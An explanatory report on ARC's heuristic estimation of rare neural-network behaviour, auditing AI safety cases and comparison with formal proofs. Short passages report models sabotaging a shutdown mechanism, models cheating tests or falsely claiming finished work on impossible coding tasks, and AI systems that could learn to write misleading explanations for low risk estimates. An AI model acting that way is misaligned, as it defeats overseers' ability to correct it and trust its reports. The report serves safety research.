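The method applies the cumulant propagation described earlier layer by layer. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the values depart from one.

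A tiny invented network shows how this works. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer computes z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and applies ReLU to get r₁ and r₂. The last unit applies ReLU to r₁ − r₂, and we want to find its average output.

1. Multiplying by weights changes the cumulants in a way we can calculate exactly. Both z₁ and z₂ have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6.
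2. After ReLU, r₁ and r₂ each have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. Their covariance is the sum of an infinite series, called a Hermite expansion. The first two terms are 0.150 and 0.029, which give 0.179, and the exact value is 0.180.
3. The difference r₁ − r₂ therefore has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.180, or about 0.32. If it were normally distributed, its average after ReLU would be 0.399 × √0.32, or about 0.23.

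The true average is 0.18. Treating r₁ and r₂ as independent would have given 0.33, so tracking the covariance removes about two thirds of the error. The rest remains because r₁ − r₂ is far from normal. More than a third of the time, z₁ and z₂ are both negative, which makes the difference exactly 0. Higher-order cumulants would describe this departure from normality.

In a wide network, each unit adds up hundreds of values, so the totals are much closer to a normal distribution and the higher-order terms are smaller. Wu and colleagues show that if the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. With K = 3, doubling the width cuts the squared error by a factor of eight.

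For a network of width n, sampling to a squared error of ε² takes time of order n²/ε², because it requires about 1/ε² runs, each with about n² multiplications per layer. The best version of cumulant propagation takes time of order n/ε², so its advantage over sampling grows with the width. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, an error target of order 1/n² or smaller, and polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, though the researchers believe they could extend it to other activation functions. The hidden constants get worse with depth.

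An obvious version of the method cuts the series short everywhere, and it fails because a unit's own variance does not shrink as the network gets wider, so the resulting error does not shrink either. Cutting the series short is safe for two different units, since their covariance is usually small, of order 1/√n. The researchers found the problem by analysing the error mathematically, and added a correction for it and another for odd values of K. When they removed both corrections, the error stopped falling with width. A safety case that uses such an estimate should include a similar error analysis, because the faulty version looks just as reasonable as the corrected one.

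### How much better than sampling?

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks up to 256 units wide, with 2 to 12 hidden layers. They compared its estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples, and measured compute by counting arithmetic operations.

For networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the method did better than sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget. In some cases, sampling would have needed more than 100 times the computation to be as accurate. With two hidden layers, it would have needed around 1,000 times as much. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to fourth order. The current code is also slower than the operation counts suggest, because minor steps take up most of the running time.

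The results on rare events matter most to the company. The researchers changed the last step so that an output counted as 1 if its original value was above 3 and as 0 otherwise, which makes the average output the probability that the original value is above 3. They gave cumulant propagation about as much computation as 5,700 samples would take. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of under 30 per cent for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probability was close to 1 in 57 million.

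The company's shared cause has a probability of 1 in 100 million, which is not much rarer. But the weights in these experiments were independent random numbers, so a mechanism like the disposal phrase, which links three separate actions, was extremely unlikely to arise, and the method did not have to find one. These results therefore support the claim that the estimator is sound for one class of networks, but not the claim that an explanation of a trained network misses nothing that matters.

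The estimates can also guide training. A model may never encounter a rare catastrophe in ordinary training, and so may never learn to avoid it, but training on an estimate of the catastrophe's probability could still steer the model away from it. As a first test, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 without using any samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and the network's weights stop being random as it learns.

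### An open contest

ARC wanted to know whether other people could improve on this, so it started the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates its average outputs within a fixed computing budget. AIcrowd ranks the final entries on previously unseen networks. Any method is allowed, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely.

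The results of the first full round did not support this. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the networks in that round were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, four times deeper than in the warm-up. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the round's best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For the second round, which had a deadline of 17 October 2026, the organizers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant propagation more competitive.

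Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. This would help explain why the shape matters so much. L/n was 1/8 in the first round and 1/64 in the second, so with K = 3 the limit falls by a factor of 512. L/n was also 1/64 in the four-layer networks of width 256, where the method did well.

Unofficial figures from the second round, from before the final ranking, fit this pattern. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a one-person entry that used third-order cumulants and ranked about tenth in September 2026. Its squared error was about 180 times lower than that of a program that tracked only means and covariances. The entrant estimates that the entry's score, which combines error and the amount of computation used, was about 200 times better than that of pure sampling. The AI model Claude wrote all of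 the code under the entrant's direction.

This entry uses a shortcut that would trouble a safety reviewer. Tracking the fourth-order cumulants in full took too much computation, but 504aldo noticed that one group of them was roughly proportional to the covariances, with a different constant at each layer. Using this pattern halved the error. But 504aldo got the constants from eight sample networks and did not know why the pattern held. This is generalization from examples, which ARC's rule about unseen behaviour is meant to exclude. It is acceptable in a contest on random networks, because new networks come from the same distribution as the old ones, but in a safety case, training could break the pattern without anyone noticing.

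### Networks that have learned something

Trained networks are much harder to explain than random ones. ARC says that designing good estimation methods for trained networks is challenging "even for tiny models". It plans to start from methods for random networks and work out how to adapt those methods after each step of training.

ARC's first serious attempt at such an explanation was for a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. Cumulant propagation may fail there, since the largest terms may be the high-order ones it drops. ARC instead proposed an explanation consisting of tables of coefficients that describe the network as a polynomial, and believed that a program could build these tables during training. Computing an estimate from the tables requires summing an infinite series. In 2025 ARC could do this by brute force only if the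 hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and it was still looking for a faster method. A full solution would still cover only a narrow class of networks.

It is also unclear what an explanation of a trained network should look like. ARC currently guesses that it should be some kind of compressed description. ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a list of random choices determine everything about the finished network. But recovering the network from this description means repeating all of its training. ARC suggests that the explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

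Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, admits in the same account that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. He writes that good small examples would be "a huge win" and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Work on mechanistic anomaly detection, which the company might have used as a backup, is mostly on hold.

### What should an explanation leave unexplained?

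A former ARC researcher, who left in January 2025, doubts that ARC can say what its explanations have to cover. Nothing inside a language model explains why it writes "Obama" after "Barack". The model learned a fact about the world, and an explanation should take that fact as given. But an explanation could then also take it as given that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, and so miss a plan to deceive them.

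Explaining too much is also a problem. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected. A program that searches for the best explanation might spend so long rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity that it never reaches anything relevant to safety. The former researcher calls this problem capacity allocation, and he had no solution to it when he left ARC.

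In 2026, ARC took a more ambitious view. It now thinks an explanation should account for all the structure in a purely computational system, such as a network playing chess against another known network. The two networks and the rules should be enough to deduce how much losing a queen lowers the chance of winning, with more accuracy than playing many games would give. The explanation should leave out unstructured details. The estimator handles these by computing for longer, so nobody has to decide in advance which details to include. For a network with a trillion weights, ARC hopes for one explanation of about the same size that can answer most questions about the network.

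Facts about the outside world must still be handled separately, which again raises the question of which ones to include. ARC proposes to learn these facts from data, to prefer simple ones, and to aim for at least those that the model could have learned. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, but "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts should not assume it. ARC considers it safe to learn about the data from samples because nature has not been optimised to fool anyone, though the model may have been.

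This is a better answer to the original objection than ARC had in 2025, and it makes the claim easier to test. It also makes the task larger, since the explanation now has to cover everything the network has learned. ARC can't yet explain networks in purely computational settings. Once it can, it expects to test its idea about simple facts quickly.

### Correlations that are not in the network

The former researcher also argues that even a perfect explanation of a model's weights could miss correlations in how people use the model, a problem that would affect the company directly. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. Multiplying the rates gives a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹² per prompt, assuming the properties are independent. If people who write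 unkind prompts also tend to write untrue ones, the real figure could be far higher.

ARC usually replied that the estimate only has to be as good as what the model "knows" about such correlations. This is reasonable if the purpose is to catch a model that is waiting for an opportunity, since the model can't plan around a pattern it hasn't picked up. The former researcher never found out exactly what "knows" means here. He also thinks minimizing the estimate in training is more promising than reading it as the real probability of a catastrophe. But a safety case needs the real probability, so the company would have to measure how often the three properties occur together among its own customers, which brings back the problem of sampling rare events.

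### Is it one theory, and does it lead to safety?

Another critic, who spent about three months at ARC, first thought that the idea conflated two unrelated things, logical proof and statistical rules of thumb. On this view, the twin prime estimate is a useful guess about numbers and does not point to a general theory that covers both proofs and rules of thumb.

He later withdrew this as a blanket objection, after thinking about the no-coincidence principle. Suppose a circuit outputs 0 on every input. One possible reason is that its output depends on only three input bits, which leaves eight cases, and eight random answers are all 0 about once in 256 times. Another is that the circuit searches for a counterexample to a theorem, and none exists. A complete list of reasons therefore requires both statistics and proof. He still expects the most ambitious form of the principle to fail, because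 some true statements have no proof and cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour. His change of mind makes the theory more plausible, but it has no bearing on whether anyone can find explanations of large networks.

A mathematician who reviewed ARC's programme in August 2026 accepts the mathematics but doubts its connection to safety. He discloses that ARC had rejected his application to work with it through a training scheme. He considers the result on random networks solid, but sees no concrete proposal for estimating rare events on real inputs. He adds that a fast estimate that can guide training helps with building AI as much as with making it safe.

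His most original objection is to the claim that nature has not been optimised to fool anyone. Much of what a deployed model reads now comes from other models, through pasted text, retrieved documents and messages between AI agents. If those models were optimised to please or mislead people, the data are no longer neutral. He accepts that sampling would still measure such data correctly. But the company would still have a problem, because its customers' inputs could change whenever another developer released a new model.

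### The odds, according to ARC

Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, describes its programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they discovered by hand, and ARC hopes that a training process can likewise explain what another training process has found. Christiano thinks the second bet has a less than even chance of succeeding.

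In August 2026 he gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do this for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. The company needs all three. The former researcher reports that people at ARC usually gave their ambitious plans a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success, and his own figure was much lower.

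Even at the higher figures, the company should not plan its deployment around having such an explanation. Christiano thinks the attempt is worthwhile at these odds because success would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI. He also expects that if ARC's current approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

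## What would an auditor check?

If the research succeeds and the company submits its safety case with an explanation of the model attached, an auditor who had no part in building the model will have to decide whether the case supports its claim. Nobody can judge the explanation by reading it, so the auditor will have to rely mostly on tests and records.

No standard covers such an audit. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues knew of no standardized guidelines even for how frontier developers should assess confidence in a safety case. A sensible order is to start with whatever the company could most easily adjust to suit the rest:

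| What the auditor checks | What would count as failure | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim and its input distribution | A small change in what counts as catastrophic pushes the estimate over the limit, or customers' inputs differ from the stated ones | The detector, sample outputs, records of use |
| The estimator | The company changed it after seeing the explanation, or it does badly on problems the company has not seen | Its code, and computing time to run it |
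| The explanation | The estimator returns a different number when rerun, or the explanation did not come from the declared process | Weights, explanation, training record |
| The search for missing structure | The company left out something it found, or the search misses faults that the auditor planted | Search logs, weights, computing time for a second search |
| The doubts left open | Staff raised a doubt that the case omits, or the decision depends on a doubt that nobody resolved | Internal reviews, interviews with staff |

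### The claim and the estimator

The company's limit of one in a billion applies to whatever its detector marks as catastrophic, so the auditor should find out how much the number depends on the detector's settings. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examine research that describes AI failures in human terms, such as deception, and scored one set of model outputs with several versions of an AI judge. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted. They also checked a published test of deception that was reported to agree with human judgements 97.1 per cent of the time, and found that 18 per cent of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to judge an answer. An auditor should vary the detector's settings and read a sample of its decisions, because a detector can have faults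 like these even when its agreement rate is high.

The company should hand over a fixed copy of the estimator before it starts work on the explanation. Otherwise it could try several defensible rules for combining explanations and pick the one with the lowest result.

The auditor then tests the estimator on problems with known answers. Christiano and colleagues suggested using mathematical questions that already have a convincing heuristic argument, and where a large revision to the answer would astonish experts. They planned to keep a large set of these questions private, since anyone could write the answers to a public set into the estimator. To pass, the estimator must return roughly the expected answer when given the known argument, and keep returning it whatever other arguments people add, including ones designed to mislead it.

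Christiano and colleagues use the example of SHA-256, a hash function that turns any input into an apparently random string of 256 bits. The chance that a given input produces 256 zeros should be about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Arguments that change this estimate by about 2⁻²⁵⁶ are easy to find, but one that changed it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in code-breaking. If mathematicians working for the auditor can change the estimate that much with a contrived argument, they have probably found a fault in the estimator rather than in the hash function. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues believed that every fully precise estimator then available would accept some spurious arguments.

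The company needs the estimator to work on neural networks, so testing it on mathematical questions is not enough. The auditor could train small networks with a shared cause hidden inside them, find the true failure rate by trying every input, and compare it with the estimate. The company should not see these networks beforehand.

### Can the estimator check the explanation?

A reader of a proof does not need to know who wrote it, because a proof verifier rejects any invalid step. ARC argues that an estimator, by contrast, does not have to reject a false description of a network.

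The process that produces explanations can guarantee that their estimates are accurate on average, even if nobody can check any single explanation. A proof of the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle for a particular training program and explaining program would give this guarantee.

ARC's other reason is that an explaining program may be able to report that training selected an unusual network, but not to confirm it with a short argument. Suppose a network's weights take up 1,000 bits, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, and each answers 0 or 1 on a million inputs as if by tossing a coin. A typical network's average answer is within about 0.0005 of 0.5. Someone with unlimited computing time checks them all and picks the one with the highest average, about 0.519. No structure in the network explains this average, because the network is just the most extreme of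 2¹⁰⁰⁰ random ones.

If the estimator ignored reports it could not verify, it would return roughly 0.5 and be wrong by about 0.019, whereas sampling 10,000 inputs would typically give an error of only 0.005. ARC says that a version with verifiable explanations would have to give the estimator more time, by a factor equal to the size of the network's description. Here that factor is 1,000, which raises the budget from 10,000 runs to ten million, enough to try every input. If there were a hundred million inputs, the estimator could not try them all, but it could still answer 0.5. The most extreme network would then average only about 0.502, so that answer would be closer than an estimate from 10,000 samples usually is.

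ARC does not expect this extra time to be practical. For a network with a trillion weights, the factor is at least a trillion. Computation equal to a million runs would grow to at least 10¹⁸ runs, about as many samples as the company would need to estimate a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ directly.

ARC's argument makes sense for a developer who controls the whole process. Its guarantee applies to the training and explaining programs, so an outside auditor who receives only the weights and an explanation can't rely on it without knowing that those programs produced them. Unless the auditor can run the more demanding check, the audit has to cover training as well. The company would need to give the auditor both programs and their random choices before training, and save the state of the network and the explanation at regular intervals. The auditor could then rerun parts of the training and compare the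 results with the saved states.

Spot checks like this are good at finding widespread tampering but are likely to miss a single change. If the company divides training into 1,000 stretches and the auditor reruns 50 of them, the auditor has only a 5 per cent chance of catching one altered stretch. A company that bought its model can't support even these checks, so its auditor would need access to the original developer's records.

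The auditor also has to ask how many models the company trained. Suppose it trained ten that are equally risky, and each estimate is independently as likely to be too high as too low. If the company submits the model with the lowest estimate, that estimate is too low unless all ten are too high, which happens one time in 1,024. ARC's guarantee is an average over the random choices in training, so it doesn't cover a model chosen from several runs for its low estimate. The remedy is to count the choice between models as part of training, so that the explaining program observes all ten runs and takes the choice into account.

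### True statements that mislead

An explanation can be misleading even if every statement in it is true. In the earlier example, where A, B and C are each +1 or −1, a valid proof that A = 1 made the estimate of their sum worse because B and C were both −1. Someone who knew all three values and wanted a high estimate could present that proof and say nothing about B and C.

The effect grows with the number of facts to choose from. If there are a hundred such values, fifty of each sign, the true sum is 0, but proving only the fifty positive ones raises the estimate to 50. Similarly, the company's researchers might find twenty features of the model that raise the estimated risk and twenty that lower it. If they submitted only those that lower it, an auditor could confirm every one and still approve a risk estimate that was far too low.

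Christiano and colleagues show that letting an opponent reply can fail as a remedy, even if both sides are honest. In a small version of their example, the debaters help estimate the sum of 300 hidden numbers. Each number is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so the estimate counts each unseen number as 0. Suppose 100 of the numbers are twos and 200 are minus ones, so the true sum is 0. Two debaters take turns revealing one number each. One wants a high estimate and reveals twos, while the other wants a low estimate and reveals minus ones. After 50 turns each, the estimate is 100 − 50 = 50, and after 100 turns each, it is 200 − 100 = 100. It returns to 0 only when every number has been revealed. In the original example, which uses an infinite sum, the estimate grows without limit although the true value is finite.

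The debater who wants a high estimate wins here because each of their turns is worth twice as much. In the company's case, the developer may have the advantage. There may be many facts that lower the estimated risk, while the one that raises it, such as the disposal phrase, may take a very long search to find. Giving the developer and its critics equal budgets would not make that contest fair.

A proven limit on a quantity does not always keep its estimate stable. Christiano and colleagues construct a quantity that must lie between −1 and 1, and show that selected arguments can move the estimate close to either end and back again any number of times.

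It helps an auditor to know how the company selected its arguments. If the auditor knows that the company looked for the argument that lowered the estimate most, the auditor knows that it found no stronger one. The estimator can't take this into account, because it makes no assumptions about where its explanations come from. Christiano and colleagues think that the worst effects of selection occur only for badly behaved quantities. They write that if selection could do as much damage to arbitrary quantities, it would call into question the entire project of formalizing heuristic arguments. But they have no definition of a well-behaved quantity, so an auditor can't yet check whether the probability of a catastrophe is one.

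### The record of the search

To show how it selected its evidence, the company should declare in advance which parts of the network it will examine, which methods it will use, and the computing time for each. It should then use all of that time and submit everything it finds, whether a finding raises or lowers the estimate. Each new finding can move the estimate in either direction, so a company that stopped as soon as the estimate fell below the limit would pass more often than it should.

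Developers have blind spots about their own systems, so Barrett and colleagues recommend "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company, whose explicit job is to find flaws in its reasoning. The auditor should choose this team and pay it partly for each defeater it finds, since a team that depends on the company for its next contract has a reason not to find any. If there isn't time to pursue every doubt, Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking them by how much each would lower confidence, whether it would break the logic of the case, how likely it is to hold up, and how much effort it would take to resolve.

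Two separate searches also give a rough estimate of how much remains undiscovered. Suppose the company's team finds 20 relations between parts of the network, the outside team finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The outside team has found half of the relations the company's team found. If it is equally good at finding the others, its 15 are about half of the total, so there should be about 30 relations. The teams have found 25 between them, which leaves about five.

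Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, but the method assumes the two searches are independent. If some relations are very hard for anyone to find, both teams will miss them, and the overlap between their lists will make the search look more complete than it is. Planted faults have a similar limitation, since they only measure how well a team finds the kinds of fault an auditor thought to plant.

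### Rival explanations

Another explanation may fit the evidence just as well as the company's. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues in which several internal mechanisms produced identical patterns of inputs and outputs, and even random networks yielded convincing but spurious explanations. An auditor can therefore run the company's explaining program on a copy of the model with its weights shuffled. If the program reports as much structure in the shuffled copy as in the real model, its reports are weak evidence.

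The choice between rival explanations can change what a result means for safety. Gupta and colleagues describe experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, in what looked like self-preservation. Investigators later traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. Different safeguards are needed depending on which explanation is right, even though the observed behaviour is the same.

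In the company's case, the two important rival explanations are that the three conditions are independent and that they have a shared cause. Both predict nearly the same results for any sample the company could feasibly test, but their risk estimates differ by a factor of ten billion. Surprise accounting would favour independence, because the shared-cause explanation needs about 27 extra bits to pick out one input in a hundred million, and those bits explain nothing about a sample in which the catastrophe never occurs. The auditor should therefore ask for the highest risk given by any explanation that fits about as well as the best-scoring one.

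The company could fairly object that no explanation would ever pass this test, because a critic can invent a shared cause for any network. A reasonable rule would require the critic to identify a specific mechanism in the weights and predict something the company's explanation does not. For example, a critic might name an internal signal and predict that switching it off will stop the model from deleting backups on certain inputs. The company should meet a similar standard. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, note recent calls for claims in the field to be falsifiable and reproducible. In an audit, this means the company states in advance which results would make it withdraw its explanation.

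### How much is a clean search worth?

If neither team finds a shared cause, the auditor still has to decide how much this should count. A claim can be very probable because people believed it from the start, even if the evidence added little support. Barrett and colleagues therefore apply measures from Bloomfield and Rushby's method that compare the claim's probability before and after the evidence. The simplest is the difference between the two.

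Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that the model has no shared cause and that it has one that produces a catastrophe with probability 10⁻⁸ per sample. A million samples without a catastrophe are almost certain in the first case and 99 per cent likely in the second, so observing them raises the probability of "no shared cause" from 50 per cent to only 50.25 per cent. If instead a search team that would find such a cause nine times out of ten finds nothing, the probability rises from 50 to 91 per cent.

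If a second, independent team of equal skill also found nothing, the probability would rise to 99 per cent. But if the second team used the same tools, it might find only one in ten of the causes that the first team missed. The probability would then reach only 92 per cent, so the second search would add very little. Barrett and colleagues give a formula for this, in which further evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone but unsurprising if the claim were true.

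Someone has to supply the numbers for these calculations, such as "nine times out of ten". Barrett and colleagues tried using a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, each given a role such as economist or policy analyst. The panel gave probabilities in up to five rounds, and saw a summary of the answers after each round. They tested it on 100 forecasting questions that had already been settled. The panel tended to disagree more when its forecast was wrong, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

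An auditor can rerun such a panel much more easily than a panel of human experts. But its members are all the same model with different job titles, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. If there is a record of how often the search team has found planted faults, it would be a better source for the numbers.

### What does the decision-maker understand?

The executive who approves the deployment may know little about the explanation. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that the audit also check how well the executive understands it. They argue that a good safety case used to be evidence that its authors understood the system, but that it is weaker evidence when developers are in a hurry and AI tools can produce a coherent document that nobody has thought through.

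One proposal is to prepare two documents. The first sets out why the available understanding is enough for the decision. In the second, the decision-maker states what they personally understand, and supports this by showing that they can explain the case, reason through it, predict how it would change if the facts changed, challenge it, and revise it. To show this, they might have to defend the case without AI assistance, or respond to an AI-generated argument that sounds plausible but is wrong.

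Nobody can understand every part of a large safety case, so the statement separates what the decision-maker can defend alone from what they take on trust. They have to say why that trust is justified. They also keep a register of what they don't understand and note whether the decision depends on it.

An executive at the company could probably explain the claim, the detector and the input distribution. They could describe the heuristic explanation's role in the case but could not follow its contents, on which the decision depends. Under this proposal, the executive must close such a gap in understanding, have justified trust that covers it, or treat it as a reason not to decide. Nobody can close this gap by reading the explanation, so the executive would need grounds for trust. Those grounds can come only from the tests of the estimator, the record of training and the search for defeaters.

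Under the proposal, reviewers also look for facts that were left out to make a case coherent. For example, they ask whether the case holds together only because its authors drew the boundary of the system too narrowly or smoothed over disagreement among experts. If the decision-maker feels uneasy about a case without knowing why, that prompts a more directed search, and any unease that remains afterwards becomes a defeater. The proposal also requires authors to identify simplifications that are not literally true and to argue that they are true enough for the decision. The presumption of independence is one such simplification whenever the company knows that the parts are only approximately independent.

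Barrett and colleagues have not yet shown that the statement works. They tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of a book about superintelligence. They devised tests of understanding but did not try them on decision-makers, so we don't know whether the tests can distinguish real understanding from good coaching. The exercise did expose a practical obstacle, because a customer that builds a product on a frontier model would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, and frontier developers do not currently make such cases available.

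### When AI systems write the case

Developers may use AI systems to write the explanation, the safety case or both. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that when AI agents do most of the research behind a safety assessment, the assessment could be convincing and disastrously wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

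Developers train AI agents on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that human reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people rarely make. An agent might, for instance, save a test for hidden scheming as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. Bowkis and colleagues cite reports from two developers on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Reviewers can catch many such errors now, but this will be harder if agents produce far more material or make arguments that no human can follow.

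The other danger is in adding up the evidence. Suppose agents write ten papers, each giving some reason to think a new model is safe. The risk is low if the papers are independent, but if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave and that theory is wrong, all ten fail. An auditor could ask for only the few most important papers, but would then have to trust whichever agent selected them.

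An estimator protects against some of this, because polished writing has no effect on it. But it can still accept reports it can't verify, and selected facts can mislead it. If the company rewards an AI system for explanations that lead to low estimates, the system may learn to exploit both weaknesses without anything like an intention to deceive. The auditor should therefore ask how the company trained the system that wrote the explanation, and treat any reward for a low estimate as a failure of the audit. The auditor's own AI tools need the same scrutiny, particularly if they come from the same model family as the company's system.

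Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment in which one team instructs an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. An auditor could adapt this by giving the company's reviewers a case with known faults and measuring how often they miss errors that an AI system has hidden. Errors planted by hand would be a poor substitute, because people already know how to look for that kind.

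## How does this evidence compare with formal verification?

The auditor would have much less to check if the company could prove its claim. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification on every input in a stated set. For a neural network, the premises are the weights and the rules of arithmetic, and the conclusion is usually a bound, such as "no input in this set makes the output exceed 0.5". The proof would still hold if someone later discovered a strange mechanism inside the network, because that mechanism consists of the same weights the proof already covers.

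The two-input network used earlier to explain cumulants shows how such a proof works. Its last unit outputs r₁ − r₂, or 0 if the difference is negative. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, r₁ = x₁ and r₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Interval bound propagation, a simple method, finds the range of each value in turn. Since r₁ is at most 1 and r₂ is at least 0, the output is at most 1. This proof is valid, but the bound is loose because it ignores that r₁ and r₂ both depend on x₁. The difference r₁ − r₂ equals 0.4x₁ − 0.8x₂, so the output never exceeds 0.4.

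The method ignores that r₁ and r₂ share the input x₁. Ignoring a shared input makes a proof's bound looser but still true, whereas it makes a heuristic estimate wrong, as in the three-input circuit. We can tighten the bound with more computation by splitting the range of x₁ and bounding each piece separately. Splitting it in half lowers the overall bound to 0.7, and splitting it into four pieces lowers it to 0.55. But a network with thousands of inputs has far too many pieces to check one by one.

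### One kind of transformer, proved and estimated

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which ARC supported, studied whether understanding a network makes proofs about it shorter. The researchers trained 151 transformers, each with about 8,000 weights, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible sequences. The researchers then worked out that a network pays more attention to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and copies whatever it attends to.

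Each proof consists of a program that computes a lower bound on a network's true accuracy from its weights, and an ordinary mathematical argument that the bound holds for any weights. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes no computation. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, most of them between these extremes.

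The "cubic" proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. If a network is right on all of these simplified sequences that use only a given sequence's numbers and have the same largest and last numbers, it is provably also right on the given sequence. The proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force and still establishes an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent.

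Shortening the proofs further requires more understanding. To save computation, the researchers bounded parts of the network separately and added up the worst cases, even where no single sequence could produce all of them. The interval method treated r₁ and r₂ the same way. The best of these proofs gave an average bound of 70.2 per cent. It moves the predictable part of one term into another before taking the worst case of each, and without this step the bound was only 34.9 per cent.

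In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) produced a heuristic estimate for a model of the same design. His method tracks the distribution of each internal value, summarized by ten averages, one for each tenth. It calculates the network's raw attention scores with no error beyond what this summary introduces. When the network then compares the score for the largest number with the total of all the scores, Wu treats the scores as independent. A proof would have to allow for the worst combination of scores or show that it never occurs.

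| Method | Computation | Result | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force proof | 140 trillion operations | At least 99.92% | 99.92% |
| Cubic proof | 34 million operations | At least 95.3% | 99.92% |
| Best shorter proof | 2 million operations | At least 70.2% | 99.92% |
| The same without the trick | 2 million operations | At least 34.9% | 99.92% |
| Trivial proof | None | At least 0% | 99.92% |
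| Wu's heuristic estimate | About 3 seconds on his computer | About 99.992% | 99.990% |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others. ARC says the estimate is for the same model, but Wu's version takes ten distinct numbers as input, and he measured the average probability that the network gives to the right answer. The general contrast still holds. The cubic proof allows for about 60 times as many mistakes as the networks make, while Wu's estimate of the error is only about a fifth too low.

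A proof can understate a network's accuracy but can't overstate it, which is the more dangerous error. A heuristic estimate can err in either direction. When Wu added random noise to the weights to make 100 worse networks, his estimates of their accuracy were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. He measured the true accuracy by running each network on 10,000 random inputs, which has a standard error of at most half a percentage point, so sampling was more accurate than his estimates for these networks. Wu also suspects that his explanation would take more bits to state than surprise accounting allows.

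### Why ARC expects proofs to fail on large networks

According to the researchers' formulas, going from four numbers to ten multiplies the computation needed for brute force by about 170 billion, but the computation needed for the cubic proof by only about six. Because understanding helps this much, it may seem reasonable to be optimistic about understanding a large network well enough to prove that it is safe.

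ARC thinks this is unrealistic because the notion of proof is too strict. Its argument has roughly four steps:

1. A proof has to cover every way the parts of a network affect one another, including effects that are incidental to the behaviour in question.
2. Unless someone can prove more about such an effect, the proof has to assume the worst about it.
3. Often the only thing to prove is that there is no pattern in these effects, and a lack of structure is hard to prove.
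4. The worst cases accumulate, so for a large network the bound becomes too loose to be useful.

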